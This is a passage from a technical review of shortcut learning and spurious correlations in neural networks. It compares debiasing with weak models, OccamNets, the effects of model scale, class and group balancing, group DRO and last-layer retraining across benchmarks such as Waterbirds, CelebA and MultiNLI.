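Sanh and colleagues explain that a stronger weak model gets more of the training examples confidently right, including many that require real understanding. The main model then receives almost no gradient from these examples, so the few that remain have a large influence on its training. Those are mostly examples where the usual cues mislead.

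The weak model's overconfidence could also explain why the main model did worse than guessing. Suppose some examples have two possible labels, and label A is right 90% of the time, but the weak model gives A a probability of 0.99. The loss is lowest when the combined probability is 0.90. To lower it from 0.99 to 0.90, the main model has to give A a probability of about 0.08. The combined prediction is then well calibrated, but the main model used alone chooses the other label and is wrong 90% of the time.

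Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) found the same problem in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*. When they trained a smaller model by itself, froze it and combined it with a larger one, the larger model always did poorly, sometimes close to chance. They concluded that the smaller model had probably learned far more than the shortcut.

They solved this by training both models together. The total loss is the loss of the combined prediction plus 0.2 times the smaller model's loss. This term encourages the smaller model to learn the patterns it can represent, which leaves the complex ones to the larger model.

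To keep both models from learning the same pattern, Clark and colleagues also require each one to predict the label as well as it can from its own features. If two labels are equally common and both models use a cue that is right 90% of the time, each model gives the indicated label a probability of 0.90. Multiplying the models' probabilities for each label and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the indicated label 0.99, which is overconfident. Training can reduce the loss by removing the cue from one of the models. This pushes the two sets of features towards being independent given the label.

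This method raised accuracy by 13 points on digits whose background colour no longer matched the label, and by 3 points on HANS. On photographs of animals with misleading backgrounds, it raised accuracy by less than 2 points, while a method that used advance knowledge of the backgrounds raised it by 9.

When Clark and colleagues used the same architecture for both models, the results were often worse than with no correction. The difference in capacity therefore helped to separate simple patterns from complex ones. Clark and colleagues assume that the simple patterns are the spurious ones, but they say that this is not guaranteed.

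### Are weak models really more biased?

A weak model can be a good shortcut detector even if it relies on the shortcut no more than a strong model does, because it only has to fail on the examples that the shortcut does not solve. A large network that relies on the shortcut just as heavily may be useless as a detector, because it memorises those examples.

Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, provide a good example. Their "too-good-to-be-true prior" is the belief that a simple solution to a difficult problem is probably a shortcut. They trained a small network with a single convolutional layer and gave each training image a weight of

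$$w=1-p(y\mid x),$$

where p(y | x) is the small network's probability for the right label. An image that it classifies confidently and correctly therefore has almost no influence on the large network.

They tested this on all 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, adding an artificial shortcut to 30% of the training images. In one version, the shortcut was a three-pixel line in the corner, red for one class and blue for the other. The large network was a ResNet-56. The small network's weights distinguished images with the line from those without it with 91.5% accuracy. Weights from a second ResNet-56 were only 70.0% accurate, the same as labeling every image as having no line.

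The small network's weights also made the large network more accurate on images where the line indicated the wrong class. The benefit was smaller for pairs of classes that were easy to tell apart, such as frogs and ships, possibly because the small network could learn some of the real differences between them. These results show that a network with limited capacity is a better detector, but they do not compare how much the two networks relied on the line.

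In another experiment, Dagaev and colleagues trained a linear classifier and a ResNet-56 on coloured digits and tested them on plain ones. The linear classifier, the smaller model, relied less on the colour shortcut.

| | Trained and tested on plain digits | Trained and tested on coloured digits | Trained on coloured, tested on plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear classifier** | 90.8% | 97.0% | 61.7% |
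| **ResNet-56** | 99.6% | 99.9% | 38.4% |

The linear classifier was 23 points more accurate than the ResNet once the colour was gone. Dagaev and colleagues present the experiment as a way to detect shortcuts, because a simple model nearly matching a large one on a difficult task suggests that a shortcut exists. But the linear classifier also scored 90.8% on plain digits, so its high score on coloured ones is weak evidence of a shortcut.

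In *FACTS*, Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) used a penalty to weaken a large network instead of using a small network. They trained ResNet-50 networks with penalties of different strengths and kept the network that best separated the examples within each class into confident successes and confident failures. They then clustered the examples to find the groups in which the shortcut fails. On a dataset of objects in different surroundings, the penalised network's training accuracy was 23 points higher on examples that fit the shortcut than on those that contradicted it, compared with a gap of 0.1 points for an ordinary network.

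Yenamandra and colleagues take this as proof that the penalty amplified the shortcut, but an ordinary network can also close the gap by memorising its training set. Sagawa and colleagues provide better evidence with their test results on Waterbirds, where a strong penalty made an ERM network much less accurate on the worst group. The assumption behind *FACTS* therefore seems to hold for heavily penalised networks on that dataset.

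A full-size model can also serve as the weak one if it is trained on little data. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) trained BERT-Base on only 2,000 MultiNLI examples and used it as the weak model. The main model then scored 55.2% on the hard half of HANS, about the same as the 56.4% that Sanh and colleagues reached using TinyBERT. Both weak models have low effective capacity, though only TinyBERT has few parameters.

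Utama and colleagues also tested directly whether BERT learns shortcuts first. They added a number to some of the training sentence pairs, and this number usually indicated the right label. Early in training, accuracy reached 100% on test pairs where the number was right and fell almost to 0% where it was wrong. But an artificial cue like this is much easier to learn than most real ones.

Some methods restrict the weak model's input to ensure that it is biased. *DBR* (2025) uses a one-layer network whose only input is a few words from each example that correlate strongly with the labels. This requires choosing the suspicious words in advance, a step that methods based on capacity are meant to avoid.

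Even a biased weak model may not identify the examples that the main model solves by a shortcut. *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances* (2021) compared main models with two common kinds of weak model, one with limited capacity and one that saw only part of the input. On MultiNLI and a fact-checking dataset, the main model treated a third to a half of the examples differently from the weak ones. Giving less weight to every example the weak model gets right may therefore waste examples that the main model was not solving by a shortcut.

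### A method with the roles reversed

In *DeNetDM*, Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Kappiyath and colleagues (2024) also use a product of experts, but they expect the deeper network to learn the shortcut and the shallower one to learn the core feature. They trained two networks together, one with three hidden layers and one with a single hidden layer, on digits whose colour usually matched the label. The deeper network came to rely on the colour, which left the shallower one to learn the digit's shape. They then trained a new network to copy the shallow one and avoid what the deep one had learned.

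When 1% of the training digits had a misleading colour, this final network scored 85.2% on a test set where colour was no help, compared with 50.3% for ERM and 71.3% for group DRO. The researchers trained it without group labels but used some to choose their settings. When both networks had the same depth, either one could learn the colour, depending on the run.

They argue theoretically that each layer tends to lose some information, and that attributes which take many dimensions to represent are lost fastest. A deep network should therefore keep colour more easily than shape, assuming both predict the label equally well. The argument fits the experiments of Hermann and colleagues, in which adding layers increased shortcut bias under ordinary training.

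The results for TinyBERT and the shallow network are compatible because the tasks differ in difficulty. A network with one hidden layer can recognise handwritten digits quite well, so it doesn't have to rely on colour. TinyBERT has much more trouble telling whether one sentence entails another, so it has little to rely on besides the shortcut. Whether a weaker model is more biased therefore depends on whether it can learn the core feature.

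### Networks that use only what they need

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2022) argue in *OccamNets* that preferring simple solutions can protect against shortcuts. Their networks have enough capacity for difficult examples but are designed to use as little of it as possible on each example.

An OccamNet limits the depth it uses by making predictions at several points, or exits, along the network. A gate at each exit estimates whether the prediction there is right, and the image goes on to deeper layers only if that prediction is probably wrong. The network also scores each location in the image separately. During training, a penalty pushes locations with below-average evidence for the right label to favour no label, so the prediction relies on a smaller area.

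The researchers converted a ResNet-18 in this way and compared it with the original on three datasets. In Biased MNIST, a model must recognise a digit in a larger picture. Six spurious cues each match the digit in 95% of the training images: its size, its colour, the background's texture and colour, and the identity and colour of nearby letters. COCO-on-Places has objects pasted onto backgrounds, and BAR has photographs of people doing activities in their typical settings, such as climbing on rock. The table gives accuracy on test images in which the usual cues do not help.

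| | Biased MNIST | COCO-on-Places | BAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-18, ERM** | 36.8% | 35.6% | 51.3% |
| **ResNet-18, group DRO** | 19.2% | 35.3% | 38.7% |
| **OccamNet version** | 65.0% | 43.4% | 52.6% |

The gains on Biased MNIST and COCO-on-Places are far larger than the variation between runs, but the gain on BAR is not. Group DRO may have done badly on Biased MNIST because each combination of the digit and all six cues counted as a separate group, which made many groups tiny.

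The OccamNet had 8 million parameters and the ResNet-18 had 12 million, but the smaller size does not seem to be the reason OccamNet did better. With only one exit, at the end, its accuracy on Biased MNIST dropped to 35.9%, about the same as the ordinary ResNet's. Without the penalty on image area, its accuracy was 48.2%.

### Two meanings of "simple"

Dagaev and colleagues call a rule simple if a weak model can learn it. Shrestha and colleagues instead judge simplicity by how much of the image and the network a prediction uses. They argue that a simple rule for Biased MNIST would use only the digit's shape, while the most complex would combine the digit with every other cue. Colour is simple by the first standard, but a rule that uses both colour and shape is more complex by the second than one that uses shape alone.

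The table shows how this kind of simplicity affects the accuracy gap for each cue, which is the difference in accuracy between test images where the cue matches the digit and those where it does not.

| | ResNet-18 | OccamNet version |
|---|---|---|
| **Nearby letters** | 11 points | 0 points |
| **Background texture** | 44 points | 19 points |
| **Digit size** | 56 points | 33 points |
| **Digit colour** | 46 points | 35 points |

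The OccamNet ignored the letters completely, as one would expect from a network that uses less of the image. It still relied heavily on the digit's size and colour. These cues are visible in the same place as the digit's shape, so a preference for small areas cannot remove them.

OccamNets contain their own weak, biased model, which is the network's earliest exit. Training makes this exit concentrate on images that are already easy for it, which amplifies its reliance on shortcuts, and the network never uses it at test time. An image that the exit's gate scores as easy gets a weight of about 0.1 at the next exit, and one that it scores as hard gets a weight of up to 1.1. Dagaev and colleagues use a weak model in much the same way. This weighting was not essential to OccamNets, since with equal weights accuracy fell by 2.6 points on COCO-on-Places but rose by 1.3 points on Biased MNIST.

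Shrestha and colleagues respond to the evidence that small or compressed models do worse on minority groups by pointing out that Hooker and colleagues did not vary depth. They argue that a network is more robust when it uses only the capacity each example requires. The two findings are compatible because pruning removes capacity for every image, whereas an OccamNet can still use its full depth when an image requires it, as it did for half of the images in COCO-on-Places.

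The two approaches would conflict on a cue that is both easy to learn and confined to a small area, such as the coloured line in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Dagaev and colleagues would treat a prediction based on that line as suspicious, while an OccamNet could make it at an early exit from a few pixels. Biased MNIST provides a partial test, because the colour of the letters is also an easy cue away from the digit. The OccamNet ignored it, but the digit's own colour was just as easy to use, so the network had less need for cues elsewhere.

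## Does scale help pretrained models and language models?

A network trained from scratch has to learn the core feature from the same biased data that contain the shortcut, but a pretrained network may already represent the core feature before fine-tuning. Its size can affect both what it learns in pretraining and how it fits the biased dataset afterwards. Larger pretrained networks usually do better on the worst group if fine-tuning balances the classes. The evidence is more mixed for models used without further training.

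*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* gives one reason to expect pretraining to help. When a network contained layers trained on clean data, its final layers shifted towards core features, although the network made more errors on fully skewed datasets.

### What a frozen network already represents

Freezing a pretrained network makes it easier to see what pretraining contributed, because training can change only the classifier on top. Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026), in *$A^2$*, froze two networks from DINOv2, a family of image networks pretrained without labels. One had 21 million parameters and the other 1.1 billion. For each network, they fitted one linear classifier to its output by ERM and another on group-balanced data.

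The table gives worst-group accuracy, except in the last row, which gives worst-class accuracy. Spawrious contains images of dogs against misleading backgrounds. In the last two tasks, the surroundings in the test photographs never appear in training.

| | Small, ERM | Large, ERM | Small, balanced | Large, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds** | 72.7% | 92.8% | 90.4% | 96.4% |
| **Spawrious, easier version** | 71.7% | 77.7% | 74.9% | 89.9% |
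| **Spawrious, harder version** | 25.0% | 52.4% | 49.9% | 73.9% |
| **Cats and dogs** | 56.0% | 76.8% | 54.5% | 74.2% |
| **Eight animals** | 63.2% | 75.9% | 72.0% | 76.6% |

The larger network did better on every task under both objectives, but on Waterbirds, balancing the groups reduced its lead from 20 points to 6. The small network's output must therefore have contained enough information about the birds to reach 90% worst-group accuracy, and the ERM classifier left much of it unused.

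Smaller networks were nevertheless better at locating the object. A network's attention map shows how much weight it gives to each patch of an image. In the newer DINOv3 family, a network with 21 million parameters put 77% of this weight inside the box around the bird in Waterbirds, while one with 6.7 billion put 58% there. Rammohan and colleagues found broadly the same trend in five families of networks pretrained on images alone, but not in those pretrained on images with captions.

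They therefore used a small DINOv2 network to choose two crops from each image and the large one to encode the crops. With an ERM classifier, worst-group accuracy rose from 92.8% to 95.3% on Waterbirds and from 52.4% to 64.6% on the harder version of Spawrious, but worst-class accuracy on the eight animals fell from 75.9% to 70.8%.

### Balancing classes instead of groups

The most detailed study of size in fine-tuned networks comes from LaBonte and colleagues, who balanced the classes rather than the groups. Class balancing gives each label the same total weight, so it needs no labels for the spurious attribute. Group balancing gives the same weight to each combination of label and attribute. On CelebA, the two produce very different mixtures:

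| | Original share | After class balancing | After group balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Women not blond** | 44.0% | 25.9% | 25% |
| **Men not blond** | 41.1% | 24.1% | 25% |
| **Blond women** | 14.1% | 47.1% | 25% |
| **Blond men** | 0.9% | 2.9% | 25% |

Class balancing more than triples the share of blond men, but blond women still outnumber blond men by more than 16 to 1. It also makes gender a better cue overall. A classifier that labels every woman blond and every man not blond is right on 55% of the original data and 71% of the class-balanced data. Class balancing does remove the advantage of labelling nearly everyone not blond.

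The best way to balance classes depends on which class contains the rare groups. Discarding examples from the larger class worked best on CelebA, where that class has no small group. It did harm on Waterbirds, where cutting the landbirds from 3,682 to 1,113 to match the waterbirds leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water.

Giving the smaller class more weight or sampling it more often keeps all the data, but on CelebA and CivilComments this led to the late collapse in worst-group accuracy described earlier. LaBonte and colleagues therefore combined the two approaches by discarding part of the larger class, for example until it was twice the size of the smaller one, and then sampling both classes equally often. On Waterbirds, a two-to-one ratio leaves about 111 landbirds on water.

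This mixture gave a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% on Waterbirds with the largest ConvNeXt-V2 image network tested, and 77.6% on CivilComments with BERT-Base and a ratio of three to one. Discarding alone gave 74.1% on CelebA. So the best method on each dataset discarded some data, which fits the earlier finding by Sagawa and colleagues that subsampling lets larger models do better while reweighting does not.

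### Larger networks with balanced classes

To test the effect of model size, LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned six versions of ConvNeXt-V2, with 3.4 to 88 million parameters, on Waterbirds and CelebA. They fine-tuned five versions of BERT, with 4 to 109 million parameters, on CivilComments and MultiNLI. They also tested three sizes of Swin Transformer and five ResNets. Within each family, every size had the same pretraining data. Apart from any class balancing, they minimized the ordinary average loss, and they did not use early stopping.

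Larger networks generally had higher worst-group accuracy when trained with suitable class balancing. The gain was up to 12 points among networks that could fit all their training data and up to 40 points among those that could not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, worst-group accuracy stayed level or fell as size increased. Average accuracy rose with size in both cases, so it would not have revealed this difference.

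The trend varied between datasets:

- **Waterbirds and CelebA:** ConvNeXt-V2 continued to improve with size even after it was large enough to fit every training example.
- **CivilComments:** Worst-group accuracy fell slightly once BERT was large enough to fit every example. The declines without suitable balancing were also steepest here.
- **MultiNLI:** No version of BERT fitted all the data, and larger versions did much better. The three classes are already the same size, so this was plain ERM.

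The CivilComments result agrees with Gee and colleagues' finding that smaller BERT models did slightly better on that dataset under ERM. The large gain on MultiNLI is weaker evidence about shortcuts because BERT-Tiny does badly on the whole task.

LaBonte and colleagues also repeated the ResNet experiments of Pham and colleagues, this time balancing the classes. On Waterbirds, balancing made the benefit of size much clearer, both when they fine-tuned the whole network and when they trained only its last layer. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy at every size but did not change the trend. Since ConvNeXt-V2 improved with size on CelebA, the benefit of size depends on the architecture as well as the balancing.

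One weakness is that the main fine-tuning runs used the same initial learning rate for every model size. Barsbey and colleagues found that the learning rate can change which network size looks best, so tuning it separately for each size might alter some of these trends.

### Why a minority group can still do worse

Balancing the classes leaves large differences in accuracy between groups with the same label. LaBonte and colleagues looked for a cause in the features, the list of numbers that a network passes to its final layer. For each group g, they calculated the covariance matrix $\Sigma_g$, which describes how widely the group's features spread in each direction. Its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1(\Sigma_g)$, is the variance in the direction of greatest spread. They then compared the minority and majority groups within each class:

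$$\frac{\lambda_1(\Sigma_{\text{minority}})}{\lambda_1(\Sigma_{\text{majority}})}.$$

The ratio was at least 1 for every class on all four datasets, except for one class in a single CelebA run. Minority groups therefore spread more widely than majority groups with the same label. However, a majority group in one class could spread more widely than a minority group in another.

A wider spread can cause errors in a group even if the group's average is on the correct side of the decision boundary. Suppose two groups are normally distributed and both averages are on the correct side, 2 units from the boundary. If the standard deviation in the direction of the boundary is 1 for the first group and 1.5 for the second, about 2% of the first group and 9% of the second fall on the wrong side.

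The direction of greatest spread may not point towards the boundary, so a high ratio does not guarantee low accuracy. Still, the class with the highest ratio also had the largest accuracy gap in 9 of 12 runs, including all six on CelebA and CivilComments. The researchers measured this in only one size of ConvNeXt-V2 and one of BERT, so these results do not explain why larger networks did better.

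### Image classifiers without fine-tuning

Many people use a pretrained model without adapting it to their task. A vision-language model, for example, can classify a photograph by comparing it with written descriptions of each class. Any shortcut it uses comes from the captioned images it was pretrained on, because it was not trained on a biased dataset for the task.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 vision-language models, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, on CelebA and UrbanCars. The UrbanCars images show urban and country cars pasted onto scenes with two misleading cues, the background and a nearby object such as a cow. Across all the models, the rank correlation between the number of parameters and accuracy was 0.68 on ImageNet, a general test of object recognition. The correlation with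 worst-group accuracy was 0.48 on CelebA and 0.05 on UrbanCars.

The models behind these correlations differ in more than size, so the researchers also compared 26 pairs of models that shared the same family, training data, image resolution and patch size. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 pairs, by an average of 2.6 points. On CelebA, the larger model had lower worst-group accuracy in 16 pairs, and the average change was −0.6 points.

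On UrbanCars, the larger model did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13, with an average change of −4.2 points. A few large drops must account for much of that average. This is good evidence that larger models do not reliably do better on UrbanCars, but weak evidence that they usually do worse.

Training data mattered more consistently. The number of training images correlated with worst-group accuracy at 0.57 on CelebA and 0.41 on UrbanCars. Models trained on one filtered dataset averaged 78.7% on the worst group of UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for those trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap to filtering alone, although the two sets of models also differed in architecture.

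### Misleading text in a prompt

Larger language models are less influenced by false statements in a prompt but more influenced by irrelevant words. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to favour a word because it has just appeared in the text. They tested seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and repeated the experiment on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion.

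A language model gives each possible next word a score. The researchers put a short text before a factual question and measured how much the text raised the score of a wrong answer it contained. They modelled this effect as proportional to $N^b$, where N is the number of parameters. A negative b means that the effect was smaller in larger models.

| Text before "The capital of Germany is" | b for Cerebras-GPT | b for Pythia |
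|---|---|---|
| **False:** "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −0.33 | −0.26 |
| **Related:** "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." | −0.13 | −0.09 |
| **Irrelevant:** "The water is warm." | +0.09 | +0.08 |
| **Random:** "Calculator." | +0.22 | +0.16 |

From the smallest Cerebras-GPT model to the largest, the effect of a false statement fell from 9.69 to 2.30, while the effect of a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. Raising a word's score by s multiplies its odds by $e^s$ relative to a word whose score has not changed, so a random word in the prompt multiplied its own odds by about 2 in the smallest model and 7 in the largest. A false statement still had the greater effect in the largest model, multiplying the odds by about 10.

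Part of the increase for random words may reflect a general growth in scores with model size. Without any added text, the score of the right answer also grew with size, roughly as $N^{0.13}$. The measurements are changes in scores, so they do not show how often a model gave the wrong answer.

Contextual entrainment is also not quite a shortcut, because nothing in the prompt suggests that "calculator" is a reliable guide to the answer. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a closer case called Hindsight Neglect, in which the model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. In every worked example in the prompt, good bets won and bad bets lost, so the outcome also predicted the right answer. On new questions where the outcome was misleading, small models guessed more or less at random, while larger ones followed the outcome and were consistently wrong. The small models did better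 only because they could use neither the shortcut nor the core rule.

### Rare tasks and retention

Larger models may also do better on minority groups because they retain more from rare examples. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, tested retention using OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They added examples of two artificial tasks, comparison and modular addition, to ordinary pretraining text, at frequencies from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks, and they could solve examples that had not appeared in training.

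Huang and colleagues explain this with a simpler model that can keep only N features. If task k makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the data, and its feature j accounts for $\lambda_{k,j}$ of the variation in its answers, the value of that feature for reducing the average loss is

$$u_{k,j}=\pi_k\lambda_{k,j}.$$

The best model of width N keeps the N features with the highest values. Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and in both tasks feature j has strength $1/j^2$. The common task's first four features have values of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, while the rare task's first feature has a value of 0.05. The model therefore learns nothing about the rare task until it has room for a fifth feature.

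A small model briefly learns something from each batch of rare examples, but updates for the common tasks then overwrite it. A larger model has room to learn the common tasks well, after which their updates become weak and the rare task's features can accumulate. To test this, the researchers left longer gaps between rare examples while keeping their total number the same. In the simpler model, longer gaps hurt narrow networks much more than wide ones.

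In the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, retaining rare examples had the opposite effect, because a large network could memorise them and keep using the shortcut. The OLMo tasks involved no shortcut, so Huang and colleagues' results show that size helps with rare examples, but not whether it helps when a simpler rule already fits most of the data.

Advanced language models still learn simpler rules of this kind. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studies accidental patterns in the data that developers use to turn a language model into an assistant. For instance, if the coding examples use unusually formal language, the model may respond to any formal request with code. GPT-5.1 answered a plain list of what to do in different kinds of weather by writing a program. The researchers traced many failures in Tülu 3, a model with public training data, to specific patterns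 in that data. These results are evidence that shortcuts persist in capable models, but they don't show whether size makes shortcuts more or less likely.

### Shortcuts in studies that do not isolate size

Two other 2026 studies are relevant to capacity or capability but do not compare different sizes of the same model. *Entangled by Design* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues, 2026) compared a linear model with TabPFN, a pretrained transformer for tabular data. Both predict from labelled examples supplied with the question. The linear model minimises the squared error on those examples plus a small penalty, while TabPFN uses them without updating its parameters.

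The researchers simulated patient records that each contain a true health signal and a distortion from the hospital's equipment. The distortion correlates with the outcome but does not affect it. They replaced each part in turn with values from elsewhere and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They then divided the change from replacing the distortion by the change from replacing the health signal. A ratio above 1 means the model is more sensitive to the spurious signal.

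TabPFN had a higher ratio than the linear model in only 15 of 64 settings, mostly where the spurious signal was strong. A higher ratio did not necessarily mean worse predictions. In one of those 15 settings, TabPFN's ratio was 5.78 and the linear model's was 3.56, but TabPFN had a lower error on data from new hospitals (3.49 compared with 5.15). Increasing the number of examples from 16 to 512 raised the linear model's ratio from 2.0 to 3.5 where the spurious signal was strong and lowered it from 1.1 to 0.8 where the signal was weak.

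Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, found that shortcuts persist in the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but they studied only that model, so their results don't show how size affects shortcuts. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, which usually required a web search, and 500 math questions, which usually required running code. The reward depended only on the final answer. In each experiment, they added an irrelevant cue, such as a tag resembling a web index entry, to every question of one kind.

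After training with that tag on the factual questions, the model searched the web on 40.1% of simple maths problems with the tag and 0.9% of those without it. With another cue, the effect almost disappeared when only 70% of the training questions with the cue were factual. Penalising searches that a second language model judged unnecessary also removed the effect.

Cues suggesting code had little effect when placed on the maths questions. During training, the model had improved on the factual questions but hardly at all on the maths. Yang and colleagues infer that a model must learn to use a tool effectively before it can associate the tool with a spurious cue. This resembles Hindsight Neglect, where only the more capable models could use the shortcut. Their evidence is limited to two tasks and one training run per condition.

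## When is group DRO worth its cost over simpler balancing?

On most of the standard datasets, group DRO has no clear advantage in worst-group accuracy over weighting the groups equally or training on equal numbers of examples from each. The exception is MultiNLI, where it leads by about 8 points. Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, and its results depend heavily on early stopping and the strength of the penalty.

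### Accuracy, tuning and labels

Idrissi and colleagues gave every method the same tuning budget. On each dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings per method, ran each combination five times, and picked the one with the best worst-group validation accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracy. Only ERM and class reweighting need no group labels in training.

| | ERM | Class reweighting | Group reweighting | Group subsampling | Group DRO |
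|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CelebA** | 79.7% | 82.9% | 84.3% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| **Waterbirds** | 85.5% | 86.1% | 87.6% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| **MultiNLI** | 67.6% | 68.0% | 69.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |
| **CivilComments** | 61.3% | 67.5% | 72.0% | 71.8% | 69.9% |
| **Average** | 73.5% | 76.2% | 78.4% | 78.8% | 80.5% |

The three methods that use group labels in training differ significantly only on MultiNLI. Without that dataset, the averages are 81.3% for reweighting, 82.2% for subsampling and 81.3% for group DRO. Group DRO's lead in the last row therefore comes entirely from MultiNLI, where negation words are probably not the main source of difficulty.

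The methods differ more in what they require from the user. In the next table, the first two rows show averages over the four datasets, and the third shows the median time.

| | ERM | Class reweighting | Group reweighting | Group subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Points lost by choosing settings on average accuracy** | 15.6 | 13.1 | 17.2 | 10.4 | 14.9 |
| **Points lost without early stopping or a strong penalty** | 9.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 | 1.5 | 10.3 |
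| **Minutes per pass through the data** | 39 | 39 | 33 | 5 | 39 |

Group labels helped more in choosing the final model than in training it. Class reweighting, which needs no group labels in training, scores 4.3 points lower on average than group DRO. Choosing settings without group labels lowers the score by at least 10 points with any of these methods. Someone who can label only a few thousand examples should therefore start with the validation set.

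Subsampling is the only method that hardly needs regularisation, as one would expect if it works by removing examples rather than weighting them. Each pass is also much faster, but subsampling doesn't always process fewer images in total. On CelebA, the best subsampling run processed about 45,000 images and the best group DRO run about 2.5 million. On Waterbirds, subsampling processed more, because its best run made 175 passes through 224 images while the best group DRO run made six passes through all 4,795.

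Group DRO was not especially sensitive to its settings. Its five best combinations of settings on each dataset were within 2 points of each other, whereas ERM's differed by up to 6. But Idrissi and colleagues fixed the step size for the group weights at 0.1 instead of tuning it. They recommend trying subsampling first.

### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a network is a linear classifier that combines the features from the earlier layers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, propose correcting only this layer:

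1. Train the whole network by ERM, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others.
3. Take held-out examples with group labels and subsample them to balance the groups.
4. Fit a new last layer to the frozen features of these examples by logistic regression.

They repeat the last two steps with ten random subsamples and average the resulting weights. The only setting to tune is the strength of a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. The table compares the results with group DRO's, listing worst-group accuracy first and average accuracy in brackets.

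| | ERM | Group DRO | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds** | 74.9% (98.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) | 92.9% (94.2%) |
| **CelebA** | 46.9% (95.3%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 88.3% (91.3%) |
| **MultiNLI** | 65.9% (82.8%) | 77.7% (81.4%) | 74.7% (82.1%) |
| **CivilComments** | 55.6% (92.1%) | 69.9% (88.9%) | 70.1% (87.2%) |

Retraining the last layer roughly matched group DRO on three datasets and was 3 points worse on MultiNLI. The two methods' average accuracies were within 2 points of each other on all four datasets, and both were lower than ERM's.

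Retraining only the last layer takes considerably less compute than group DRO, which has to train the whole network again for every combination of settings. A new last layer takes minutes to train on a single GPU. Last-layer retraining needs group labels only for the validation set, and the other methods need those labels anyway to choose their settings.

The comparison favours retraining in one respect, because retraining fits the last layer to validation examples that group DRO uses only for tuning. This matters most on Waterbirds, where the validation set has balanced backgrounds, so the rare groups make up a much larger share of it than of the training set.

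### Are the features or the last layer at fault?

If replacing only the last layer fixes a network, the earlier layers must already have represented the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this on Waterbirds by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. A ResNet-50 trained by ERM on images whose background always matched the bird had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on the ordinary test images and 94.0% on the grey ones, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds.

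That network started from pretrained weights, but a smaller one trained from scratch gave similar results. The smaller network was trained on images with a handwritten zero or one at the top, which was the shortcut, and a more complex picture below, which was the core feature. When the top digit matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer still reached high accuracy if the lower picture was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck. When even 1% of the training images contradicted the shortcut, the new last layer did nearly as well as possible on all three versions. Shah and colleagues had found that networks ignore the complex feature in such images, which is true of their predictions, although the networks often still learn to represent it.

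Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, asked whether group DRO produces better features than ERM. They trained networks with several objectives, then retrained the last layer of each in the same way. The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after retraining.

| | Waterbirds, before | Waterbirds, after | CelebA, before | CelebA, after |
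|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ERM** | 69% | 91% | 44% | 89% |
| **Reweighting, full training** | 68% | 91% | 49% | 85% |
| **Reweighting, early stopping** | 77% | 91% | 84% | 90% |
| **Group DRO, full training** | 68% | 88% | 66% | 90% |
| **Group DRO, early stopping** | 91% | 90% | 91% | 91% |

Before the last layer was retrained, group DRO with early stopping did far better than ERM. Afterwards, no method beat ERM by more than about 2 points on any of the six datasets. Group DRO's advantage must therefore come mostly from how its last layer weights the features. Early stopping also seems to work mainly through the last layer, since the fully trained networks recovered nearly all their lost accuracy when that layer was retrained.

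A large network that "uses" the shortcut may therefore rely on the background for its predictions while its features describe both the background and the bird. Menon and colleagues had reached a similar view of large networks, and they corrected the networks by retraining the last layer or moving the threshold between the labels. In the Waterbirds size experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, the harm had to come from the final weights, because the models were linear classifiers on fixed random features.

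Menon and colleagues reused training examples to retrain the last layer, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that held-out examples work significantly better. This is probably because a network that has memorised its rare training examples can already classify them easily, so retraining on them does little to make the new last layer rely on the core feature.

Networks with higher average accuracy also tended to have better features. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on each of Waterbirds and CelebA, with different architectures and pretraining. After they retrained the last layer, worst-group accuracy rose almost linearly with the original network's average accuracy, and a large ConvNeXt reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. Before retraining, the best worst-group accuracy on CelebA was only 51%, from a network that was not the best on average. A stronger network's better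 features may therefore not improve worst-group accuracy until its last layer is retrained. The networks differed in more than size, so this is only indirect evidence about size.

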